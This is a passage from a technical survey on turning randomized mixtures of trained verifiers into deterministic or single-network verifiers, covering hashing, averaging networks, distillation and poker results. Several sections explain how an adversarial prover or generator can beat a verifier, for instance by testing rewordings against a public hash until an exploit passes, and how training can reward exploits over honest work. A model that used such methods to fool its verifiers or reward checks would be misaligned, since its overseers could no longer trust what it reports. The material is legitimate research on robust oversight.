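with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of hash, where $P(x)$ is the share of the relevant submissions that are identical to $x$. Suppose a verifier receives 10,000 different wrong answers equally often, each with an acceptance rate of 1/3. With 95% probability, the hashed rule accepts between 31% and 36% of them. If all the wrong submissions are copies of one text, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, because the rule accepts either every copy or none.

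No deterministic rule can avoid this problem. Cotter and colleagues prove that for any mixture there is a measure of error on which every deterministic rule differs from it by at least

$$\max_x\; P(x)\,\min\{f(x),\,1-f(x)\}.$$

An exploit with an acceptance rate of 1/3 that makes up half the submissions therefore forces a gap of at least 1/6. But the gap can favour the verifier, since a rule that always rejects this exploit is a better verifier even though it approximates the mixture poorly. Singh and Khim make the related point that the bound concerns how well a deterministic rule can approximate a stochastic one, not which performs better.

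The experiments did not include an adversary. They used linear classifiers on six datasets, with fairness constraints that the training method could meet only by mixing. On data about law students' bar exam results, replacing the mixture with a cut-off of one half changed the sum of four true positive rates by 0.099 on test data, while hashing changed it by 0.001. The cut-off did badly on three of the six datasets, but hashing stayed close to the mixture on all six.

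More recently, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) achieved the same with regions instead of a hash in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. They study learning when an adversary has replaced a share $\eta$ of the training examples. A randomized classifier can bring its error close to $\eta$, while in some cases no deterministic classifier can get below $2\eta$. But for certain spread-out distributions, including the Gaussian, they remove the randomness with almost no increase in error. They divide the input space into regions that each have a probability of at most $1/M$, draw one classifier at random for each region and keep it permanently. With $M = 2\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, the error rises by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $M$ is 738. The adversary changes only the training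 data, and the test inputs still come from the original distribution.

Matching a mixture on several distributions at once can be much harder, which would matter to a developer who expects several kinds of prover, each with its own typical submissions. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, show that turning a randomized predictor for several distributions into a deterministic one is computationally hard in general, even when fitting the best predictor to a single dataset is easy. They also identify a structural condition that makes an efficient conversion possible. Hashing is always fast, but its error bound is weak when a few inputs account for much of a distribution, so it does not contradict the hardness result.

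### Similar submissions, different verdicts

Hashing maps similar inputs to unrelated values. If two submissions both have acceptance rate $a$ and the hash treats them independently, they get different verdicts with probability $2a(1-a)$. For two wordings of a version A exploit, this probability is 4/9, even if the wordings differ by only a single space.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, treat this as a failure of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. They measure the difference between two inputs by a distance $d$ between 0 and 1 and call a stochastic classifier metric-fair if

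$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \alpha\, d(x,x') + \beta.$$

For a deterministic rule drawn from a family, the left side becomes the probability that the two inputs get different verdicts. Wu and colleagues construct datasets of any size on which the mixture is fair with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, but hashing gives the inputs in every pair different verdicts about half the time, which is no better than flipping a coin for each input.

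Using a single random threshold for all inputs preserves fairness exactly, because submissions with equal acceptance rates always get the same verdict. But its averages can be far from the mixture's. In version A, a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a 1/3 chance of letting all exploits through and a 2/3 chance of letting none through, and adding submissions does not narrow the gap.

Their repair combines the two ideas. A locality-sensitive hash first sorts submissions into groups, so that two submissions land in different groups with probability exactly $d(x,x')$. An ordinary hash then gives each group its own threshold. This raises $\alpha$ by at most 1/2 and $\beta$ by at most $2/k$. Their example starts from a mixture with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ and uses 500 thresholds. With probability at least 3/4 over the choice of hashes, at least 76% of pairs within a distance of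 0.05 get identical verdicts. The averages stay close to the mixture's as long as the submissions spread over many groups.

Fairness in this sense also discourages manipulation. If $d$ is the cost of changing one submission into another and acceptance is worth 1, a prover gains at most $(\alpha-1)d + \beta$ from the change. The prover therefore gains nothing under a mixture with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and its expected gain under the repaired rule is at most $d/2 + 2/k$. But the bound for the repaired rule is an average over the choice of hashes, so it protects only against a prover that does not know which hashes the developer drew.

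### Rewording until a lenient verifier decides

The averages in these theorems assume that the submissions come from a distribution fixed before the developer draws the hash, but a prover can adapt its submissions to the rule. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spammer who defeats a hashed filter by sending many variants of one message that differ only in spacing. Each variant has a new hash value, so the formula for repeated attempts applies to variants instead of identical copies, and a variant that passes once will pass every time.

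The table shows the chance that at least one submission of exploit 1 passes in version A. The prover facing a public hash tries out rewordings on its own computer before it submits anything.

| How the rule picks a verifier | One submission | Five identical copies | Five rewordings | Further copies of a text that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random draw | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1/3 pass |
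| Hash with a secret key | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.87 | all pass |
| Public hash | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | all pass |

If the rule is public, the guarantee falls to the pure-strategy level. With an acceptance rate of $a$, the prover needs to try about $1/a$ rewordings to find one that the rule assigns to a verifier that misses the exploit. Computing a hash takes almost no time, so even an acceptance rate of one in a million gives little protection. A majority panel that is right on every input does not have this weakness.

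If the rule depends on a secret key, the prover can test its rewordings only by submitting them to the verifier. The best tool for this is a pseudorandom function, which combines the key with the text so that no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish the outputs from truly random numbers. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such functions from standard cryptographic assumptions. Each new text then gets an effectively independent draw, whatever the prover has learned from earlier verdicts. If the verifier uses an equilibrium mixture, it catches each new wrong text with a probability of at least the value of the game, up to a negligible error. This guarantee does not cover wrong texts that have already passed, which will pass again if resubmitted.

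Repeated queries show the prover which texts pass and, as with random draws, roughly how often each exploit gets through, but they do not reveal the key of a pseudorandom function. Simpler hashes reveal more. For example, a standard pairwise independent family computes $h(x) = ax + b$ modulo a prime number, with $a$ and $b$ secret, and two known outputs are enough to solve for both. A verdict gives only partial information about an output, so the prover would need more queries to find $a$ and $b$, but pairwise independence alone does not prevent this. Changing the key periodically makes the prover restart its search, but it can also change the verdicts on honest work. A developer who publishes the whole system for others to run cannot keep the key secret.

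Grouping similar texts, as in the repair by Wu and colleagues, slows a prover that makes only small edits. After the verifier rejects a version A exploit, a rewording at distance 0.05 has a 5% chance of landing in a new group and then a 1/3 chance of passing, or 1 in 60 overall. A larger rewording still gets a nearly independent draw. The protection therefore depends on whether the distance measure counts two phrasings of the same bad argument as close. A measure based on shared words would put a thorough paraphrase far from the original, while a learned measure of meaning would give the prover another network to attack.

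Wu and colleagues report no experiments, and Cotter and colleagues did not use language models in theirs, so these rules are untested with language-model verifiers. During reinforcement learning, a hashed verifier's rewards should average out to the mixture's acceptance rate as long as the generator keeps varying its wording. If the generator settles on one wording that happens to pass, the rewards no longer reflect that average.

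### Deterministic verifiers in complexity theory

Complexity theory has a precise result on what a verifier loses when the prover can predict its choices. The result compares two classes of yes-or-no problems, NP and PSPACE. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. One example is whether a large Sudoku grid has a solution, because a completed grid is quick to check even if it is slow to find. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins certain board games on boards of any size.

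An interactive proof with a deterministic polynomial-time verifier can handle only problems in NP. The prover can predict every question, so it can write out the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary proof. A verifier that asks random questions can handle all of PSPACE, as Adi Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved that the two differ.

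This limit applies to polynomial-time verifiers that must give a guarantee on problems of every length against a prover with unlimited computing power. A trained network has a fixed size, reads texts of limited length and makes some mistakes anyway, so the theorem doesn't estimate how much robustness the network loses without random draws. A verifier with a secret key also falls outside the deterministic case, because the prover cannot predict its questions.

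### The Fiat-Shamir transform

Cryptographers have studied replacing a verifier's random draws with a hash since 1986, when Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed what is now called the Fiat-Shamir transform. It applies to protocols in which the verifier sends only random challenges. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the claim and all the messages so far, then publishes a single proof that anyone can check. If the prover changes a message to suit a challenge, the challenge changes too. Digital signatures and many proof systems for blockchains rely on this method.

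The main security argument models the hash as a random oracle, a random function that everyone can query but nobody can analyse. If a protocol with one challenge accepts a false claim with probability at most $\epsilon$, a prover that makes $Q$ queries to the oracle succeeds with probability at most about $Q\epsilon$. The prover's chance of success can be higher in protocols with several rounds. The circuit-checking protocol described earlier has an error below $2^{-49}$ with a live verifier. If that bound were tight, a prover testing a billion hashed challenges per second would find an accepted proof of a false claim in about a week. Designers therefore aim for much smaller errors, often around $2^{-128}$.

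A mixture of trained verifiers starts with far larger errors, and repeating the challenge, as cryptographers do, does not suit it well. If the hash drew 81 verifiers in version A and all of them had to accept, an exploit would pass with probability $3^{-81}$, or about $2^{-128}$. But a correct answer that each drawn verifier accepts with probability 0.9 would pass only about one time in 5,000.

The random-oracle argument also has a gap, because a real hash is a short program that anyone can inspect and run. Goldwasser and Yael Kalai showed in 2003 that some specially constructed protocols are secure with a live verifier but insecure under the transform, whatever hash is used. For two decades, many cryptographers considered such examples too artificial to matter in practice. *How to Prove False Statements* (Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, 2025) then demonstrated a failure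 in a proof system of a kind that developers use. If the prover can choose which program to make claims about, it can design one for which the system accepts a false result. This works because a program can compute the hash itself, which is impossible with a random oracle. The same protocol remains sound when a live verifier draws its challenges at random.

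## How large one network must be to represent the mixture

Panels, threshold rules and hashed rules all keep every verifier in the population. A developer who wants to deploy a single network can build one that contains the whole population, but must then work out how large it has to be. Two quite different designs can be described as "a mixture in one network".

An averaging network runs every member on the submission $x$ and outputs the weighted average of their scores, $\bar s(x) = \sum_i p_i s_i(x)$, where each score lies between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). It is deterministic, so the same submission always gets the same score. A noise-input network takes a random number $z$ as an extra input and uses it to select one member. If $e_i(z)$ is 1 for the selected member and 0 for the others, the network can output

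$$\sum_i \max\{0,\; s_i(x) + e_i(z) - 1\}.$$

Every term except the selected member's is zero, so the output is that member's score. This network has a single set of weights but is still a randomized ensemble, so the prover must not be able to predict $z$.

### When averaging preserves the mixture's payoff

Suppose the prover's payoff is the score itself, as when a developer uses the verifier's score as a training reward. A prover that submits $x$ expects $\sum_i p_i s_i(x)$ against a random draw and receives the same number, $\bar s(x)$, against the averaging network. This equality holds for every submission, so the two verifiers have the same best responses and the same exploitability. The averaging network needs no randomness, and the prover gains nothing from knowing its weights.

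The equality holds only if the payoff is linear in the score, so each extra hundredth of a point is worth the same to the prover. It fails if the training method clips rewards or only ranks the answers. It also fails if there is a pass mark, as the table shows for four wrong answers and three equally weighted verifiers.

| Scores from the three verifiers | Average score | Random draw accepts (pass mark 0.5) | Averaging network accepts (pass mark 0.5) |
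|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (version A) | 0.33 | 1/3 of the time | never |
| 1, 1, 0 (version B) | 0.67 | 2/3 of the time | always |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.57 | 1/3 of the time | always |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.43 | 2/3 of the time | never |

In the last two rows, the result also differs from a majority vote. In the third row, one overconfident verifier outweighs two that would have rejected the answer. When its score is used to accept or reject an answer, the averaging network applies a threshold to scores, and the choice of threshold matters as much as it does when counting votes.

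If the verifier's payoff is concave in its score, a network that outputs the mixture's average score does at least as well on average as a verifier drawn at random from the mixture. Training often uses a concave payoff, the logarithm of the probability the verifier assigns to the right verdict. Suppose two equally likely verifiers score a wrong answer at 0.9 and 0.1. A random draw between them has an expected log score of $(\ln 0.1 + \ln 0.9)/2 = -1.20$, while the averaging network scores the answer at 0.5 and gets $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$.

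A network that matches the mixture's payoff is still open to reward hacking, because the mixture is too. In version A, an exploit earns an average reward of 1/3. If a language model solves a problem 20% of the time and the verifiers reject its honest failures, its honest attempts earn an average of 0.2, so training favours the exploit under both the random draw and the averaging network.

### From a mixture to one wider network

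Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, used averaging to explain why training a single pair of networks against each other often succeeds. Minimax theorems require a payoff that behaves well when a player averages its strategies, and averaging the weights of two networks generally produces a network unlike either. Averaging what the networks compute works much better. For a network that outputs a score, this means averaging the scores. For a network that turns random noise into a strategy, such as a prover that writes a different answer each time, it means mixing the two distributions.

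A fixed architecture usually cannot represent all these averages, so Gidel and colleagues add them to the set of allowed strategies. The enlarged game has a value and an equilibrium if the sets of models are compact (which bounded weights help to ensure) and the payoff is concave in one player's model and convex in the other's. This follows from Maurice Sion's 1958 extension of von Neumann's theorem. But the equilibrium may average over infinitely many networks.

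The next step finds a short list that does nearly as well. It adapts the sampling argument of Lipton and Young, who counted the prover's possible submissions. Gidel and colleagues instead divide the opponent's possible weights into small regions within which the payoff hardly changes, and count the regions. If the opponent has $d$ weights of total size at most $R$, an average of

$$K \le \frac{4D^2 d}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4LR\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

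networks comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value. Here $D$ is the range of the payoff and $L$ limits how fast it changes with the weights. This step requires a payoff that is linear in each player's model.

The last step combines the $K$ networks into one. For scores, the construction places the networks side by side, multiplies each one's final layer by its share of the average, and adds the results. The combined network computes the average exactly, whatever activation function the members use. It has $Kp$ weights if each member has $p$. If the scores to be averaged are probabilities that each network computes from a raw output, the sum must come after that conversion.

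For networks with a noise input, the construction is only approximate and needs more assumptions. The members must use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their only input must be one random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Their outputs must lie between 0 and 1 and must be constant for inputs outside the range from 0 to 1. The combined network divides this input range into $K$ equal intervals and stretches each one to serve as the noise for one member. A ReLU network's output cannot jump, so at each boundary it passes through a narrow ramp, where it may match neither member's output. With $K(p+6)$ parameters and weights up to $K$ times the members' limit $R$, the combined network gives any event a probability within $1/R$ of the true mixture's.

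Combining the steps gives the main theorem. Among networks with $p$ parameters, there is a pair that approximately attains the value of a game between much smaller networks. Each of the large networks can lose at most about $\varepsilon$ relative to that value when it faces a small opponent. If both players choose functions, the small networks can have

$$p_\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2D}\sqrt{\frac{p}{\ln(4LR\sqrt p/\varepsilon)}}$$

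parameters. When a player uses a noise-input network, the theorem allows an additional error proportional to $1/R$ and restricts the small opponents' weights to at most $Rp_\varepsilon/p$.

### What the bounds cost in practice

In version A, a majority vote of 249 verifiers was enough for a million inputs. If each verifier has a billion parameters, a single network that averages them needs about 249 billion, counting only the verifiers' own weights. If that network were fully connected, each of its middle layers would also have a weight for every connection between different verifiers. It would then need about $249^2$ times as many weights as one verifier, or 62 trillion, and nearly all of them would be zero. A developer would therefore keep the verifiers as separate blocks, which is effectively the same as running the panel.

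The theorem can also be used in the other direction, to find what a network of a given size can withstand, but the guarantee is very weak. For a network with a billion parameters, an error of 0.1, and $D$, $L$ and $R$ all equal to 1, the square root is about 8,400, so $p_\varepsilon$ is about 420. The guarantee covers opponents with 420 parameters and compares the large network with the best average of verifiers of the same size as those opponents. A verifier that small cannot read a proof written in English, so the value it secures may be close to zero. The result depends only weakly on $L$, since making $L$ a million times larger reduces $p_\varepsilon$ only to about 300.

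In a verifier game, one player usually outputs a score and the other generates submissions, and in that case the extra conditions are restrictive too. With $R = 1$ and a payoff between 0 and 1, the additional error can be as large as 1, which makes the guarantee empty. Raising $R$ to 100 cuts the additional error to 0.01 but still limits the small provers' weights to about 0.00004. These two conditions come from fitting the prover's mixture into one network, and the verifier's half of the argument does not need them.

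The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not imply that a prover with 421 parameters can defeat a billion-parameter verifier. A trained network may withstand far larger provers than the proof covers. Much of the bound's weakness comes from counting the prover's weights. By that count, protection against billion-parameter provers would require averaging up to 5.6 trillion verifiers. But if the payoff is linear, a prover's best response is always a single submission, so a developer can count possible texts instead. For texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, Lipton and Young's bound gives about 576,000 verifiers for the same error and covers provers of any size. That is about ten million times fewer verifiers, but still far too many to deploy.

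The theorem also does not show how to train such a network. Gidel and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist by constructing them from an equilibrium, which someone would first have to find.

### The Colonel Blotto experiment

Gidel and colleagues used the game Colonel Blotto to test whether ordinary training can find a good mixture in one network. In the game, two commanders divide their armies among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans, and the larger force wins each battlefield. A good player has to randomize, because an opponent who knows the player's plan can beat it by conceding one battlefield and outnumbering the player on the others.

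The experiment used three battlefields, armies of equal size and a smoothed payoff that a network can learn from by gradient descent. Each player was a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 16 units, or about 1,100 parameters, that converted 16 random numbers into an allocation of troops. To test a trained player, Gidel and colleagues sampled 5,000 of its allocations and used gradient ascent to search for the single allocation that did best against them.

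Averaged over 40 random seeds, the gain from this best response fell as training went on. The networks also learned to avoid allocations that are easy to beat, such as spreading the troops evenly or sending nearly all of them to one battlefield, both of which lose to an opponent who concentrates on two battlefields. Training did much better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem guarantees nothing for networks this small, since its formula gives less than one parameter for the opponent at an error of 0.1, and it covers only one-dimensional noise.

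The test uses gradient ascent, which can miss the best allocation, although this is less likely in a search over three battlefields than in a search over possible proofs. More importantly, the trained player still randomizes, so the experiment is evidence that one small network can represent a mixture, but not evidence about whether a deterministic verifier can replace a mixture.

Gidel and colleagues contrast poker and Blotto, where players commit without seeing the opponent's strategy, with adversarial training, where the attacker responds to a fixed classifier. A deployed verifier is in the same position as that classifier.

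### Generative adversarial networks

An earlier result concerns generative adversarial networks, in which a generator turns random noise into images and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that if the discriminator has $p$ parameters, a mixture of roughly $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ generators can make images that any such discriminator finds almost indistinguishable from real ones. They then fitted the mixture into one generator, a noise-input network of the kind described above, with one extra layer and on the order of $p^2$ parameters. This network passes the noise through every generator in the mixture, and a "multi-way selector" disables all but one by sending the others a large negative input.

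In this equilibrium, the discriminator, which corresponds to the verifier, outputs 1/2 for every image. Arora and colleagues did not analyse mixtures of discriminators, partly because the payoff need not be linear in the discriminator's output. Their theorem therefore shows how large a generator must be to neutralise a limited discriminator, but not how large a discriminator must be to withstand a generator. The theorem also does not carry over directly to provers, because a generated image succeeds if it looks real, but a proof that looks correct can still be wrong.

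Their experiments suggest that a large network does not automatically learn to behave like a mixture. They trained five generators and five discriminators together on CIFAR-10 images, with learned weights for each. The mixture scored 7.72 on the Inception Score, which measures how recognisable and varied generated images are. A conventional single generator scored 7.16, and a single model with about as many parameters as the whole mixture scored 7.34, even after a search over 27 combinations of training settings. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in robust classification, where five boosted networks withstood attacks better than one wide model trained as a whole.

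Arora and colleagues recommended training an explicit mixture, partly because their selector does not fit the structured architectures that work best on images. Gidel and colleagues objected that this does not explain why the most successful image generators of the time used only one generator and one discriminator. The two positions are compatible if a single network can represent a mixture but training only sometimes produces one that does. Arora and colleagues also warned that backpropagation, the standard training method, may not easily find an equilibrium even if one exists.

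### One network with a strategy label

Placing members side by side wastes capacity if they all have to learn the same basic skills. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) trained a single network to represent a population of game-playing strategies. The network receives its observations of the game and a label that specifies which strategy to play. The label is a list of weights over the other strategies in the population, and the network learns to do well against opponents drawn with those weights.

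The main baseline was policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a version of double oracle that uses reinforcement learning to train each new strategy as a separate network. The game was running-with-scissors, in which two players collect objects that stand for rock, paper or scissors while seeing only part of the board. A NeuPL population of up to eight strategies beat PSRO populations of eight, even when PSRO used twice as many training steps. Sharing a network also made exploits easier to find. Agents that inherited parts of the NeuPL network learned to beat an equilibrium mixture of the first four or seven strategies, while agents that started from random weights failed to.

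Larger populations were harder to exploit, but going beyond eight strategies helped little. The number of distinct strategies levelled off at 12, even when more were allowed. Liu and colleagues suspect that new exploits had become too hard to find at that point, so the plateau may reflect the limits of the search as much as the strength of the population.

A verifier built this way would need the storage of one network and one run per decision, at least if the members share enough of their computation. To play the equilibrium mixture, the developer has to draw a new label at random for each decision, because with a fixed label the network is a pure strategy. An opponent can also sometimes infer the label from the network's behavior. In running-with-scissors, a later strategy exploited a mixture of players that each collected one kind of object by watching which objects its opponent was collecting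 and then countering them. A verifier that asks the prover several questions could reveal its label in the same way.

*Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) extends the design by training the shared network against many possible mixtures of opponents, including ones that the equilibrium solver did not propose. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this broader training with greater robustness. The original NeuPL covers only symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players have the same options, so it does not fit a prover and a verifier directly. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2024) removes that restriction. It trains one best response at a time and copies it into the shared network, with a penalty that keeps the older strategies from changing. None of these experiments used verifiers, and shared weights could give all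 the strategies the same weaknesses.

### When a network of the original size is not enough

The constructions so far give upper limits on size, so a developer might still be able to avoid the extra size by training one network of the original architecture more carefully. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this can fail even for very simple classes of predictors. A learning method is proper if it always outputs a member of the class and improper if it may output something else. The VC dimension, a measure of a class's complexity, is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. They construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper method can learn robustly, although an improper method can.

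The construction resembles version A. All the inputs have the label "yes". Every predictor labels the original inputs correctly but has flaws, which are altered versions of some inputs that it labels "no". No two predictors share a flaw. For some distribution of inputs, one predictor has no flaws that the attacker can exploit, but a limited sample does not reveal which one. Any proper method the developer uses has a probability of at least 1/7 of picking a predictor that the attacker can fool on more than 1/8 of inputs. Montasser and colleagues join such constructions for ever larger samples to obtain a class for which no number of examples is enough.

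A majority vote of any three predictors from one of these constructions has no flaws, because only one of the three is wrong at each flaw. More generally, Montasser and colleagues show that a majority vote of class members can robustly learn any class with a finite VC dimension. The number of voters depends on the complexity of the class, not on the number of alterations available to the attacker, which may be infinite. However, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, so the theorem is a poor guide to what real networks need.

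This obstacle concerns learning. In the example, a robust predictor of the original size exists, but no training method restricted to that size can reliably identify it from data. A developer can therefore still benefit from deploying a predictor larger than any member of the population, even when a robust member exists.

Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on circuit size in *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting and the Tightness of the Hardcore Theorem*. For any small advantage $\gamma$, there are yes-or-no functions for which, on every set that contains a fixed share of all inputs, some small circuit is right at a rate of $1/2 + \gamma$. But a single circuit that is right on more than 99% of all inputs must be larger than the small ones by a factor of about $1/\gamma^2$. Boosting can build such a circuit by combining about $1/\gamma^2$ small ones, so in these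 cases no other design can be smaller by more than a constant factor. For an advantage of 0.05, the size factor would be on the order of 400, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

Their proof uses a majority vote over the outputs of many different functions, each as hard to compute as possible. Any one output predicts the majority slightly better than chance, but a rule that uses only half of them is right less than 80% of the time. If the functions have nothing in common, a circuit needs separate gates for nearly every one it uses. Blanc and colleagues contrast this with Dietmar Uhlig's theorem that computing one hard function on several separate inputs takes a circuit only a little larger than computing it once.

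Trained verifiers probably fall between these extremes. They read the same submission and need many of the same skills to understand it, so one network may reproduce 249 of them with far fewer than 249 billion parameters. No theorem here gives the size of this reduction, and a smaller network that matches the population on ordinary submissions may still differ from it on the ones a prover would choose.

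## Training one network to imitate the population

A developer can train one network of ordinary size to copy the verifiers' combined behaviour, instead of building a network that contains all of them. In this method, called distillation, the population is the teacher and the single network is the student. The developer runs the whole population once on a large set of submissions, records a summary of the verdicts on each, and trains the student to predict that summary from the submission. Deployment then needs only the storage and computation of the student, but the student only approximates the population's average, which a network containing every verifier reproduces exactly.

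### What the student learns to predict

The student learns how the population behaves on the submissions the developer chooses. These could come from honest solvers, a log of real use or the provers of earlier training rounds. Submissions from earlier provers are convenient because they include the exploits that shaped each verifier. But the training loss is an average over the chosen submissions, so it can be low even if the student makes large errors on rare ones, and a prover can look for those errors.

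The developer also has to choose a training target. The table shows four options, applied to two wrong answers that are each scored by three equally weighted verifiers with a pass mark of 0.5.

| Target | Scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | Scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | What the target leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.33 | 0.67 | which verifiers accept, and how confidently |
| One verdict drawn from the mixture | "accept" 1/3 of the time | "accept" 2/3 of the time | the same, with added noise |
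| Majority label | "reject" | "accept" | also how close the vote was |
| Mean score | 0.57 | 0.43 | how many verifiers accept |

Training on the acceptance rate gives the developer the most flexibility, because they can later sample verdicts at that rate or apply any threshold. The majority label fixes the threshold at one half before training starts. That helps in version A of the three-verifier example, where a perfect student would catch every exploit, but in version B it teaches the student to accept every exploit. A student trained on acceptance rates could still separate version B's exploits, which are accepted at a rate of 2/3, from correct answers, which are always accepted, as long as its predictions are off by less than 1/6. This margin shrinks as the population grows. With 249 equally weighted verifiers, telling a unanimous vote from one with a single dissenter requires errors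 below about 0.2 percentage points.

The mean score is the natural target if the student's output will be a training reward, because it preserves the mixture's expected payoff. It is a poor target if the developer plans to require a certain number of verifiers to accept.

The loss function can change what the student learns, even with the same data. Suppose each label is one verdict drawn from the mixture, which costs one network run per submission instead of one per verifier. If the acceptance rate is $a$ and the student predicts $q$, the expected squared error is

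$$a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2,$$

which is smallest at $q=a$. The log loss has the same minimum. The expected absolute error is $a + q(1-2a)$, which is smallest at $q=0$ when $a$ is below one half and at $q=1$ when it is above. Training on sampled verdicts with absolute error therefore produces a majority vote, whether or not the developer wanted one. If the labels are exact acceptance rates, all three losses have their minimum at $q=a$.

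When a student lacks the capacity to match every rate, the loss function influences which rates it gets wrong. Squared error penalizes predicting 0.050 when the true rate is 0.001 as much as predicting 0.549 when the true rate is 0.500. Log loss penalizes the first error nearly ten times as much as the second. That suits a verifier, because the first error turns an exploit that almost never works into one that works once in 20 attempts.

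### Verifiers that act over several rounds

Copying the average verdict at each step is not enough when a verifier questions the prover or judges an argument step by step. Suppose one verifier passes both steps of an argument, another flags both, and the mixture draws each verifier with probability 1/2. A student that learns only the average for each step will independently pass each step with probability 1/2.

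| Verdicts on the two steps | Mixture | Independent coins |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Pass, flag | 0 | 1/4 |
| Flag, pass | 0 | 1/4 |
| Flag, flag | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A quarter of the time, the student passes the first step and flags the second, which the mixture never does. If a prover needs only one bad step to pass, its chance of success rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If it needs both steps to pass, its chance falls from 1/2 to 1/4, but so does the chance that an honest argument passes both steps.

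Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 how to avoid the problem in games with perfect recall, where players never forget what they have observed or done. A player using a mixed strategy randomly picks a complete plan before play begins, while a player using a behavioural strategy makes a separate random choice at each decision. In games with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, which gives each outcome the same probability as the mixed strategy does against any opponent.

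The equivalent strategy has to depend on the player's own earlier moves. In the example, the student should pass the first step with probability 1/2 and then repeat its first verdict. The general rule, which Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, state for two strategies, is

$$\sigma(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, x_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_i p_i\, x_i(s)}.$$

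Here $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that verifier $i$ makes move $a$ in situation $s$, and $p_i$ is its weight in the mixture. The factor $x_i(s)$ is the probability that verifier $i$ would have made all the moves on the verifier's side that led to $s$. The earlier moves therefore shift weight towards the verifiers most likely to have made them.

Suppose two equally weighted verifiers pass any step with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The student should pass the first step with probability 0.6. If it passes that step, the weights on the two verifiers shift to 0.75 and 0.25, and it should pass the second step with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. If it flags the first step, the weights become 0.125 and 0.875, and the probability of passing the second step falls to 0.375.

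To get these probabilities without computing any weights, a developer can draw one verifier for each conversation, let it play to the end and train the student on the full record. Labelling each step with the population's average verdict at the original weights would instead reproduce the independent coins. The student also has to see its own earlier moves, which a language model can do if it rereads the whole conversation rather than receiving only the latest message.

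Kuhn's theorem replaces a random choice of verifier with random choices at each step, so the student still has to randomize. Making the student deterministic is a separate change, with the benefits and drawbacks of a threshold or hashed rule.

### Average-strategy networks in poker

Poker programs provide some of the best evidence on how much robustness distillation loses. Good poker players have to randomize, because an opponent could otherwise infer their cards from their bets. Researchers can also compute exact exploitability for small versions of the game. Some papers add the two players' exploitabilities and others average them, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

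Heinrich and Silver's Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) builds on fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. An NFSP agent has two networks. One learns an approximate best response by reinforcement learning. The other, the average-strategy network, learns with log loss to predict the actions the agent took when playing its best responses. Each label is one past action, so this network learns to imitate a long series of best-response policies from samples of their moves.

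Heinrich and Silver measured NFSP's exploitability in Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck and two rounds of betting. It reached 0.06, while *BluffJAX* (2026) reports about 2.37 for choosing actions uniformly at random. Larger networks did better. The student needed examples from the agent's whole history, and training diverged when the memory kept only recent behaviour. Distilling only the latest few verifiers in a population would be the equivalent mistake.

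In Limit Texas Hold'em, a much larger game, Heinrich and Silver reported only win rates. They also tested a deterministic version of the student that always took its most probable action. Against SmooCT, a strong poker program, the randomized version lost about 50 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, and the deterministic one lost about 20. This does not show that the deterministic version was harder to exploit, because SmooCT was a fixed opponent that was not trained to exploit it.

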